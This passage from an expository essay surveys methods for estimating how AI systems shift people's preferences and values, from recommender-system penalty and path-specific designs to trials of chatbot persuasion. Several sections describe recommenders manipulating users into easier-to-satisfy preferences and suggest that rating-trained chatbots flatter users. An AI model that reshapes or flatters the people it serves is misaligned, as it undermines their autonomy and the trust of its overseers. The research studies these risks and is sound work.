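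Lifland stresses that research and development continue during the delay, and does not attribute the small figure to rivals. Delaying one training run is a very partial form of doing nothing, so the estimate depends on the inaction policy as well as on who follows it. The 2 to 3 days figure does not estimate what would happen if Anthropic stopped work altogether, let alone if every company did.

Forecasts for another measure show substitution within a company. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may be used to develop its successors. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model and find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers would carry on with the best model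 already in use, which is only slightly behind. That model would replace the newer one, as B and C replace A.

Countries can also substitute for one another. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination.

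## Baselines applied to the preferences of individual users

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or articles to show each user. Its choices can change what the user wants to see later, which gives some recommenders an incentive to make their users easier to please. Between 2022 and 2024, three papers applied ideas from side-effects research to this problem, and each needed a baseline for how a user's preferences would have developed otherwise.

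### Safe shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a user's preferences at step t by a list of numbers uₜ. At every step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, which they describe by a list xₜ of the same length. The user's engagement with that item is

uₜ · xₜ

which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results.

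A myopic recommender tries to increase engagement only at the current step, while a long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, tries to increase total engagement over many steps. The long-horizon recommender can therefore gain by first changing the user's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, for instance because more content matches them. Engagement figures don't measure this change, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

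Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts", which they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag large departures from these for investigation, rather than trying to list all the good and bad ways preferences can change. One safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. This is a starting-state baseline, which they call very crude. The other is the natural preference shift, the change they would expect if the user saw random recommendations. This is an inaction baseline, with random recommendations as the inaction policy.

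Their deviation measure compares how well the chosen content suits the user's actual preferences with how well it would suit the safe ones:

D = Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ − vₜ · xₜ)

Here vₜ stands for the safe preferences, and the formula uses expected values where chance plays a part. The researchers penalise both deviations during training. With the weights they chose, this amounts to maximising

Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ + u₀ · xₜ + nₜ · xₜ)

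where u₀ stands for the initial preferences and nₜ for the natural ones. The recommender therefore has to find content that would suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would be after random recommendations.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly observe a real person's true preferences. In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and all users start near 130°. Users make more predictable choices when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, where a recommender can earn more engagement. They gradually adopt preferences that they expect future content to satisfy.

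The table shows total engagement per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The second and third columns show how much users would have valued the same content under their initial or natural preferences. Rounding explains small differences in the sums.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
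| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one small region of the circle. It achieved the most engagement, but its content would have had slightly negative value to the same users under their initial preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

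The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise exactly that sum. The simulated preferences, which stayed closer to both baselines, are better evidence.

The deviation measure can be negative, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. For the long-horizon recommender, the deviation from initial preferences is 7.49 + 0.08 = 7.57 without the penalty and 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93 with it. The negative value means that the content suited users' old preferences better than their present ones. A recommender can therefore gain by showing people what they used to like.

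Outside a simulation, a company would have to estimate preferences from records of what users saw and chose. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 such records from simulated users, assuming a known rule for how people choose between items. They then used the network to train recommenders with and without the penalty. The penalty still helped, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The network's estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the one without the penalty was 7.17, more than twice the true value.

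Real records also come from people whom earlier recommenders have influenced. A forecast that starts from their present preferences includes that influence in the baseline. The researchers propose estimating a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and starting the simulation there. The baseline then represents a single user who never had a recommender, rather than one whose recommender is switched off today.

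### Whether random recommendations are natural

Natural preference shifts are ideally those of a user who could take in all available content and fully control how their own preferences develop. No such user exists, so Carroll and colleagues approximate these shifts with random recommendations, which at least remove the recommender's influence over what the user sees.

However, a random feed also removes the user's influence, so it is far from giving the user full control. Someone who clicks only on cooking videos will see no more of them than before. And a random selection still reflects the catalogue it comes from.

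An invented example shows how much the catalogue matters. Suppose a user's interest in political videos starts at 50% and each week moves a tenth of the way towards the share of political videos in the feed. The table compares three possible defaults with a recommender that keeps the user's interest at 50%.

| Default | Interest after ten weeks | Deviation if the recommender keeps it at 50% |
|---|---|---|
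| Random feed, 20% of the catalogue political | 30.5% | 19.5 points |
| Random feed, 40% of the catalogue political | 43.5% | 6.5 points |
| No feed, interest stays the same | 50% | 0 |

Researchers who study whether social media platforms amplify some content must also choose a baseline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that such studies most often use a reverse-chronological feed as the neutral baseline. Others use a different recommender or no platform at all. A chronological feed is itself biased towards whoever posts most often.

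Random recommendations are a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the recommender's selection. Calling the resulting preferences "natural" is misleading, because it suggests they are free of outside influence. In the 2022 simulation, the preferences of users with a random feed also drifted, towards the side opposite the one the trained recommenders favoured.

### Taking away the reason to change people

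In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to ensure that an agent gains nothing by changing people's preferences, rather than penalizing it for doing so.

A part of the world is called "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. Designers may be unable to say which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and it may be unethical to try.

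Let a be the agent's action, ā a default action, and Z(a) the course the delicate part takes after action a. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z(a))]

where U is the total reward. An agent with a path-specific objective maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

The objective evaluates every action as if the delicate part would develop as it does by default, so it counts only the effects that reach the reward by other paths.

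The researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns only 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself, and then take the short path.

An ordinary agent barges and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates as if the person will stay on the path. Barging then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

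An impact penalty could also prevent the barging, but only with a suitable weight β. If a person in the river counts as a deviation of 1, barging earns 10 − β, so the agent barges unless β is at least 9. The path-specific objective has no such weight, so nobody has to decide how bad it is for a person to end up in the river.

Farquhar and colleagues also consider an agent that acts at random 10% of the time and so occasionally pushes the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, and its average reward rises to 1.43. They see this as useful flexibility, because the agent adapts to changes without planning to cause them. This behaviour also implies a drawback, because the agent would have no reason to rescue the person, even if it could. An agent penalised relative to an inaction baseline would have a reason, because the person in the river would count as a deviation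 until somebody pulled them out.

### Three ways to fill in the default

A path-specific objective still needs a baseline, because someone has to specify how the delicate part would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods for doing this. The last column of the table is an inference.

| Method | What the designer assumes about preferences | Closest baseline |
|---|---|---|
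| Default policy | They develop as they would under a trusted way of behaving, such as random recommendations | Inaction, or stepwise inaction with rollouts if the forecast restarts at each decision |
| Assumed drift | They follow a simple rule for how preferences usually change | The same, but without a model of any policy |
| Fixed state | They stay as they are | Starting state, if the designer fixes them at their initial values |

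A penalty that uses initial preferences as its baseline can lead a recommender to interfere with users, because it creates an incentive to keep their preferences from changing. The path-specific agent has no such incentive, because it only calculates as if preferences stayed fixed.

The researchers tested all three methods in an existing simulation with ten types of users and ten types of articles. In the simulation, users who get good recommendations come back more often, and all users become a little more interested in whatever they see. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service.

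Each method slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy, and the default policy did slightly better than the others. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. An accurate recommender caused more, because it kept showing people the same topics. Accurate recommendations therefore changed users even when the recommender had no incentive to change them.

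Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate part of the world stable if actions that are not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but survives fumbling. Removing an agent's incentive to change the delicate part makes the agent safe only if that part is stable. One counterexample can disprove stability, but proving it is an open problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these preferences already withstand competing pressures. They add that this stability could fail if the content a person finds most interesting happens to radicalise them.

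In the invented society, a penalty on AI's five-point effect could lead a company's models to push support back down. A path-specific objective would remove that incentive. But it would also give the models no incentive to avoid the five-point effect if that effect were an unplanned result of useful answers.

Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. A researcher would have to observe how someone responds to one series of recommendations while their preferences develop as if they had seen another. Without further assumptions, experiments can measure only single-step effects, so designers need a simulation.

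### When the person judging changes

A Markov decision process normally has one fixed reward function. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which the person's reward function can change. They write the reward as R_θ(s, a), where θ is the person's cognitive state: their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an action. The AI's action a can change both θ and the outside state s.

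In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. Bob rates these actions very differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist when he rates them.

| Action | Original Bob | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
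|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, roughly as recommenders do when they maximise engagement over time. Leaving him alone for n steps gives a total of 10n. Showing him conspiracy theories gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100n − 200. The second total is larger when n is at least 3, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist even though he strongly objects at the start.

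A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it would not solve the problem in general. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention now and reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Another option is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This protects Bob if he starts with his original views. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the system will keep him one. If he changes his mind for some other reason, the system will try to change it back, because his earlier self gives −100 to leaving him alone. The researchers call this reward lock-in. Recording Bob's preferences again later may not help, since by then he may want the same treatment to continue.

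A system that serves a person's initial preferences can even change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition persuades him to start writing. He then finds that he hates being a poet, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

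### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the outcome. In their third example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she would be glad of the nudge once she had more energy.

The table shows what the best policy under each objective does to each person, starting with Bob's original views, Diana's tiredness and Derek's ambition.

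| Whose judgement counts | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influenced | Nudged | Left alone |
| The person at the end | Influenced | Nudged | Pushed into poetry |
| The person at the start | Left alone | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Left alone | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |
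| The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| A version that the designer chooses | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Every version, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone |

None of the eight is satisfactory. Most permit undesirable influence in at least one example. The two that keep the AI from influencing Bob and Derek also keep it from getting Diana off the couch, and they are so restrictive that they often rule out everything except inaction.

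Two objectives in this table use the path without AI. In the first, the system serves the preferences that the person would have had on that path. This fails to protect Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI, and that ambitious Derek would approve of the push. The natural-preference term in the 2022 penalty has the same form, so it could fail in the same way. In the second, the system may do only what leaves the person's development as it would have been without AI. This protects Derek but rules out a tutor or therapist meant to help someone change.

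Requiring every version of the person to approve sometimes allows useful change. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Undecided Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

Bob and Diana have identical columns because their examples use the same numbers. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no rule based only on those numbers can do both. A designer could get both results by choosing original Bob and energetic Diana as the judges, but would first have to decide which change was good. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that a fuller description would tell the two cases apart, but they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information.

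These problems also affect language models, which developers commonly train on human comparisons of finished responses. People judge a response after reading it, so the method resembles judging by the preferences a person has at the end. A model can then earn better ratings by flattering readers or sounding authoritative, and the researchers suggest this may help explain why chatbots tend to agree with their users.

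### Work since 2024

More recent work has developed parts of this approach, including forecasting how users respond. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against a learned model of user engagement. When the researchers altered a user's recorded history, the simulated responses changed accordingly. Over ten simulated turns, the trained recommender got more engagement than a large language model without this training. The researchers call their simulator a useful proxy for human behaviour, not an oracle. Such a simulator could help forecast preferences under a default feed, but maximising engagement within it creates the incentive that worried Carroll's team in 2022.

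Initial preferences are also harder to record than the simulations assume. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether the wording of a question can change the preferences people state. An AI system learned better from the answers when the question was reworded to fit one model of human judgment, but the results for another model were mixed. A baseline built from stated preferences therefore depends partly on the wording of the question.

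Behaviour is also an imperfect guide. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose actions do not always reflect their true interests. Such a user can steer an algorithm towards those interests only if she looks far enough ahead. Otherwise, the algorithm in effect steers her towards its own objective. If this is right, the same recommender could shift two people with the same initial preferences in different directions because one looks further ahead than the other.

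Preferences of this kind also differ from values. Kanwal and Tran, who build on the 2024 framework, distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, which can conflict within a person. The numbers in the 2022 simulation represent momentary behaviour and, as Carroll's team acknowledge, do not capture long-term preferences. A recommender could change which videos someone watches without changing what they think is right, or the reverse.

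### From one user to a society

The 2022 method estimates how each user's preferences would develop under a different recommender, then combines the estimates. Applying this method to collective values raises further problems, and most of what follows is inference.

People influence each other. Of AI's 5 points in the invented society, 2 come through friends and 3 do not. Suppose that a person's support rises by 0.4 points for every point by which everyone else's rises. If T is the total effect, then

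T = 3 + 0.4T

which gives T = 5. Now give one person a neutral assistant and leave everyone else as they are. This removes only the 1 point that comes from that person's own conversations with chatbots, because their friends and employer still use AI. Repeating the comparison for every person and averaging the results would also give 1 point, although a society without AI would differ by 5. Trials with real people face the same difficulty when they change AI use for only a few participants at a time.

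Even slight influence can spread in this way. Kanwal and Tran cite a study in which artificial agents encouraged cooperation only between certain pairs of people in a network, and cooperation increased overall.

The catalogue changes too. Treating the available videos as given is reasonable for one user but not for a whole society, where people make more of whatever recommenders promote and AI systems produce some of the content. Suppose that, in the earlier example, recommenders had led people to make more political videos, raising the share of such videos from 20% to 40%. A random feed would then leave a user's interest at 43.5% instead of 30.5%. Under this baseline, those 13 points would count as natural, although recommenders had caused them.

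Collective support can also change because a society gains and loses members. Suppose nobody in the invented society ever changes their mind, and support rises from 40% to 50% in ten years only because younger people replace older ones. Every user's deviation from their initial preferences is then zero. Using those preferences as the baseline avoids attributing ordinary generational change to AI, which could happen if the baseline were a survey from before AI arrived. But it would also miss any influence that AI had on young people before they became users, for instance through their parents or teachers.

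For the same reason, locking in individuals does not necessarily lock in a society. Even if AI kept every adult's values fixed, collective values could still change as new people grew up, unless AI also shaped what they learned. Carroll and colleagues use "lock-in" for one person whom a system keeps in a particular state, and note that this could overlap with society-wide lock-in if many people used the system for long periods.

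The researchers suggest that their framework could describe a society if the changing reward function represented its members' combined preferences. This adds the problem of how to combine those preferences. The researchers also point out that in some existing models of repeated collective decisions, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if these make people agree later. Requiring approval from every possible version of every person would prevent this, but in a large society it would probably also rule out almost every other policy.

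## Measuring how far AI has moved a society's values

Krakovna and colleagues could simulate a world in which their agent did nothing, but nobody can rerun a society's history without AI. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, describe the same difficulty with social media, since nobody can observe one society both with and without it. An analyst therefore has to use other evidence to estimate how values would have changed without AI, and each kind of evidence depends on its own assumptions.

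### Substitutes for the no-AI path

The easiest substitute is the trend from before AI. In the invented society, support for the value was rising by 1 point a year. Extending that trend gives 50% after ten years, and the analyst attributes the 5 points above it to AI. This is correct only if nothing else changed the trend. If a new school curriculum had added 2 points, support would have reached 57% and the analyst would have attributed all 7 extra points to AI. Trends can change without AI chatbots. For example, British acceptance of same-sex relationships rose quickly between 2012 and 2017, then levelled off before chatbots came into wide use.

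Places that adopted AI later are another substitute. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention research that used Facebook's gradual spread across college campuses to estimate the site's effect on mental health. Suppose one region of the invented society adopts AI at the start and another adopts it three years later. At that point, support is 44.5% in the first region and 43% in the second, and the 1.5-point difference is AI's true effect so far.

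This comparison assumes that the regions would have changed at the same rate without AI. If support in the first region was already rising 0.2 points a year faster, perhaps because its people are younger, the difference is 2.1 points. The comparison also assumes that AI's influence stays within the first region. If a third of it reaches the second through shared newspapers and relatives, the difference is 1 point. Once the second region adopts AI, neither region shows what would have happened without it.

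An analyst could also compare users with non-users, but suitable non-users are hard to find. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Most people are not among them, but many of the rest use a rival product or live with people who use AI. Those with no contact with AI probably live in places where values would have developed differently anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to find a representative group of people who do not use social media, and the same is becoming true of AI.

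Randomised trials solve one of these problems. Researchers assign AI use at random, so the groups are alike on average before the trial begins. But a trial usually lasts a few weeks and involves only a few people. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) discusses a dispute over whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. Those who doubt it cite trials in which giving up social media had only small effects. Felton replies that these trials measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks, while the claim is about what happened when nearly everyone joined and stayed for years.

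Quitting also does not undo the effects of earlier use. In an example from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, people who stop using the language app Duolingo for a week can still speak the language. Felton adds that trials of quitting and trials of joining need different participants, since nobody can quit something they have never used. As more people start using AI, fewer are eligible for a trial of joining.

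### Three chatbots and a fixed text

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (September 2026) is among the most direct tests of whether ordinary conversation with AI changes people's values. In each of three rounds, its 200 American participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote advice for the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when the poster's partner liked their current city.

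Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 150 participants to discuss the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. They prompted the chatbot to help people reason without recommending anything, and the prompt named no values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text about the dilemma.

The questionnaire measures four groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST). Participants rated short descriptions of people from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from the scores, so that the results showed priorities rather than a general habit of giving high ratings. They then calculated personal focus as

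(4 · OC + 3 · SE) / 7 − (5 · CO + 5 · ST) / 10

where the weights are the numbers of questions in each group. A positive score means that someone puts their own interests ahead of their relations with others. The effect of a chatbot is the change in its users' personal focus since the first round, minus the change in the control group.

Immediately after the conversation, this effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These shifts are small to medium relative to the spread of first-round scores (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of the change came from self-enhancement, the group of values that includes personal success. In the third round, after a new dilemma without AI, the effects were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant.

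The effect looks more lasting when measured against the starting state than against the control group. Across all four kinds of values, the overall size of each group's change from the first round was 0.36 to 0.41 after the conversations and 0.22 to 0.24 one task later, so more than half of the change remained. But the control group had also changed, and compared with that group, no shift toward personal focus remained.

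The chatbots did not make people detectably more alike in which values they put first. Participants' written advice did not converge either, although each person reused words and ideas from their own conversation. This evidence is limited, because by one measure the study could reliably detect only a narrowing of about 23 degrees or more on the circle psychologists use to arrange these values. By the third round, however, participants who had talked to a chatbot differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, a narrowing of 39% relative to the control group.

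The control group read fixed text from the same three models, under the same heading, "AI assistant". The study therefore measures what conversation adds to reading AI-written text. If the text itself changed people's priorities, that effect is in both groups and disappears when the researchers subtract one group's change from the other's. The control group's priorities did move slightly, but either the text or answering similar questions again could have caused that. Conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading, so some of the measured effect may come from extra time spent thinking.

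The shift may have happened because the models themselves favour personal goals. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose between two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. All three chose exploration and growth over benevolence and connection more often than the reverse. These results only roughly match the human ones, because exploration and growth correspond most closely to openness to change, while the participants moved mainly toward self-enhancement. Chen and colleagues also tested slightly different models and did not measure any effect on people.

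### Changes that last

Longer trials have mostly tested chatbots trying to persuade people. The trial with the longest follow-up is reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the paper's experiments, AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on British policy in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. AI changed their minds more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, which suggests it persuades mainly by supplying more information.

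The researchers contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 replied. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. An earlier trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

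A single conversation thus has a small effect on political attitudes, even when the AI is trying to persuade. This does not show that the effect of frequent use is also small. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the change. Attitudes to particular policies are also narrower than values, and people may change their view of a policy without changing their values.

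Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to values in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Ratings of actions that participants had not discussed in moral terms did not change significantly.

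These results need to be tested in a larger trial. When people answer the same question again, high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in those directions. The comparison ratings started near the middle of the scale, where this tendency is weaker. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation, but a sample of 53 people, mostly in their twenties, is small for a claim about moral values in general.

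Using AI can also change what people want from it. In a trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points among those assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal topics.

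The difference between topics is good evidence, because participants were assigned topics at random. The overall rise is weaker evidence, because it only compares the same people before and after, while AI was also becoming more familiar to everyone else. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues did include a group that talked to a person. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Some of this gap may reflect disappointment with the strangers, because participants who had wanted to talk to a human got less support than they expected.

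The other comparisons all involved AI on both sides:

| Trial | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Reading AI-written text | Next task, same session |
| Teng and colleagues | Talking to a neutral chatbot | Two weeks |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | Talking to ChatGPT about non-personal topics | Four weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Talking to ChatGPT about a non-political topic | 5 to 10 months |

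These designs are sensible for measuring the effect of a particular kind of conversation, but they miss any effect that all chatbot conversations share. Suppose any contact with a chatbot raises support for some view by 2 points, and a persuasive conversation raises it by 3 more. A trial comparing persuasive and neutral chatbots would find an effect of only 3 points, because the other 2 occur in both groups.

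### Why a trial finds one point instead of five

A control group that used no AI at all would still live in a society that does. Felton separates two effects that trials often confuse. With AI in place of social media, let Yᵢ(all) be person i's outcome if everyone uses AI, Yᵢ(none) the outcome if nobody does, and Yᵢ(only i) the outcome if person i is the only user. For n people, the two effects are

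society-wide effect = (1/n) · Σᵢ [Yᵢ(all) − Yᵢ(none)]

small-scale effect = (1/n) · Σᵢ [Yᵢ(only i) − Yᵢ(none)]

They are equal only if nobody's outcome depends on what other people use. Felton compares this to a badly ventilated building full of smokers, where one person who quits still breathes everyone else's smoke. Social media can still affect people who have given it up. Friends may show them posts or pass on their moods, their social life may have moved online, or newspapers may have changed what they print. AI could affect non-users' values similarly, for instance through a colleague's changed opinions or a textbook written with AI's help.

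Suppose 0.1 of AI's yearly 0.5 points in the invented society comes from people's own use of it. The other 0.4 reaches everyone, including people who never use AI. Researchers then randomly choose a small group to live without AI for ten years, while everyone else carries on as before.

| Group | Support after ten years |
|---|---|
| AI users | 55% |
| Trial participants without AI | 54% |
| The same society if AI had never arrived | 50% |

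The trial measures an effect of 1 point, although the true gap is 5. Recruiting more participants from across the country only makes the estimate of 1 point more precise.

A Facebook experiment during the 2010 American elections produced effects this unequal. Users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this produced 60,000 extra votes among the users themselves and another 280,000 through their friends, for a total more than five times the direct effect. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). According to *Social networks and voter turnout*, when canvassers urged one of two voters in a household to vote, 60% of the effect passed to the other.

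Other people's reactions can also work against the direct effect, so the true effect can be smaller than the one a trial finds. Suppose that AI's direct effect is still 0.1 points a year, but some people turn against the value because they associate it with AI, which lowers support by 0.05 points a year among both users and non-users. The trial again finds 1 point after ten years, but the true gap is half a point.

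Control groups can also become contaminated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this term when members of the control group gain access to the treatment, for example when colleagues tell them about an AI tool and they start using it. The measured effect is then too small, as it is when people evade a ban. The guidelines also warn that people who know they are missing out may become discouraged, which makes AI look more effective than it is.

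*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how changing recommendations for some users can contaminate the control group through the software itself, because both groups share parts of the same model. A video that becomes popular with the treated group may also rank higher for the control group, which makes the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

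Felton recommends assigning whole groups, such as schools, to one condition or the other, and suggests that such trials could be invaluable for studying widespread access to generative AI. Suppose that, of the 0.4 points that spread each year, 0.3 spread within towns and 0.1 through national media and laws. A town that lived without AI for ten years would reach 51%, and comparing it with other towns would find 4 of the 5 points but miss the 1 point that spread nationally. The trial would also be very hard to run, because schools, employers and shops would all have to give up AI too.

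Since no single method is reliable, Felton and Bak-Coleman's team both favour combining evidence with different weaknesses. In the invented society, the small trial gives 1 point, the town trial 4, and the old trend 7 if the analyst doesn't know about the new curriculum. The first two differ because influence spreads, which suggests the town trial also misses some of it. If the analyst also has reason to believe nothing was holding the old trend back, the true figure probably lies between 4 and 7. This range is wide, but it rules out the conclusion that AI had almost no effect.

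### Small and large irreversible changes

Even with a perfect no-AI path, an analyst must choose a deviation measure, and a poor one can hide the changes that matter most. In the box test, for example, the unreachability measure gave the agent the maximum penalty of 1 whether it pushed the box irreversibly into a corner or only sideways, so the agent took the shorter route and left the box in the corner.

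None of the baselines or penalty weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried prevented this. Relative reachability did, because it counts how many arrangements of the room the agent can still reach. Suppose the agent could originally reach 100 arrangements, and can still reach 95 after the sideways push but only 30 after the push into the corner. With γ = 1, the deviation is the fraction of arrangements lost, which is 0.05 for the sideways push and 0.70 for the push into the corner.

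Unreachability, applied to a society, would measure whether people could return to exactly the values they would have had without AI. They almost certainly could not, since they remember what has happened and have raised children in the meantime. The measure would therefore be at or near its maximum whether AI had changed how people greet each other or destroyed a religious tradition. The claim that AI has "irreversibly changed" a society's values is similarly uninformative because it is true of almost any change.

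### Direction, diversity and lost options

At least three measures distinguish small changes in values from large ones. The direction of change shows which values gained support and by how much. The loss of diversity shows how much more alike people's values have become. The loss of reachable alternatives shows which values people could have come to hold without AI but no longer can. The comparison between these measures and those from side-effects research is an inference, not a published result.

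To see how they differ, suppose everyone in the invented society holds one of three views. View A is the value whose support AI raises from 50% to 55%. On the no-AI path, 45% hold view B and 5% hold view C, an old tradition with its own schools and texts. Diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen adults hold different views. The last column gives the share of the three views that nobody can adopt any more.

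| What AI does | A / B / C | Change in support for A | Loss of diversity | Alternatives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 5 points for A from B | 55 / 40 / 5 | +5 points | 0.01 | 0 |
| Wins over all of C's followers to B, but its schools and texts survive | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Does the same, and C's schools and texts disappear | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 1/3 |

If an analyst looks only at support for A, the second and third cases appear to involve no change. The diversity figure does change, but it is the same in both cases, even though people can return to view C only in the second. Only the last column shows whether people could return to a view that nobody currently holds.

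*Deflecting the Value Compass* measured both the direction and the diversity of people's values. The average shift toward personal focus appeared immediately and faded by the next task, while the narrowing in how strongly people ranked their values was clear only then. A researcher who measured only one of these changes would have missed the other. But a short experiment cannot show whether any values have become unreachable for a whole society.

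Of the three measures, the loss of reachable alternatives is the closest to relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. It also depends on the baseline in the same way. If view C would have died out without AI, for instance because its followers had few children, its loss is part of the no-AI baseline and does not count as an effect of AI. With a discount factor, the measure could also count views that are still available but have become harder to adopt, such as a tradition that once had local schools and now survives only in an archive.

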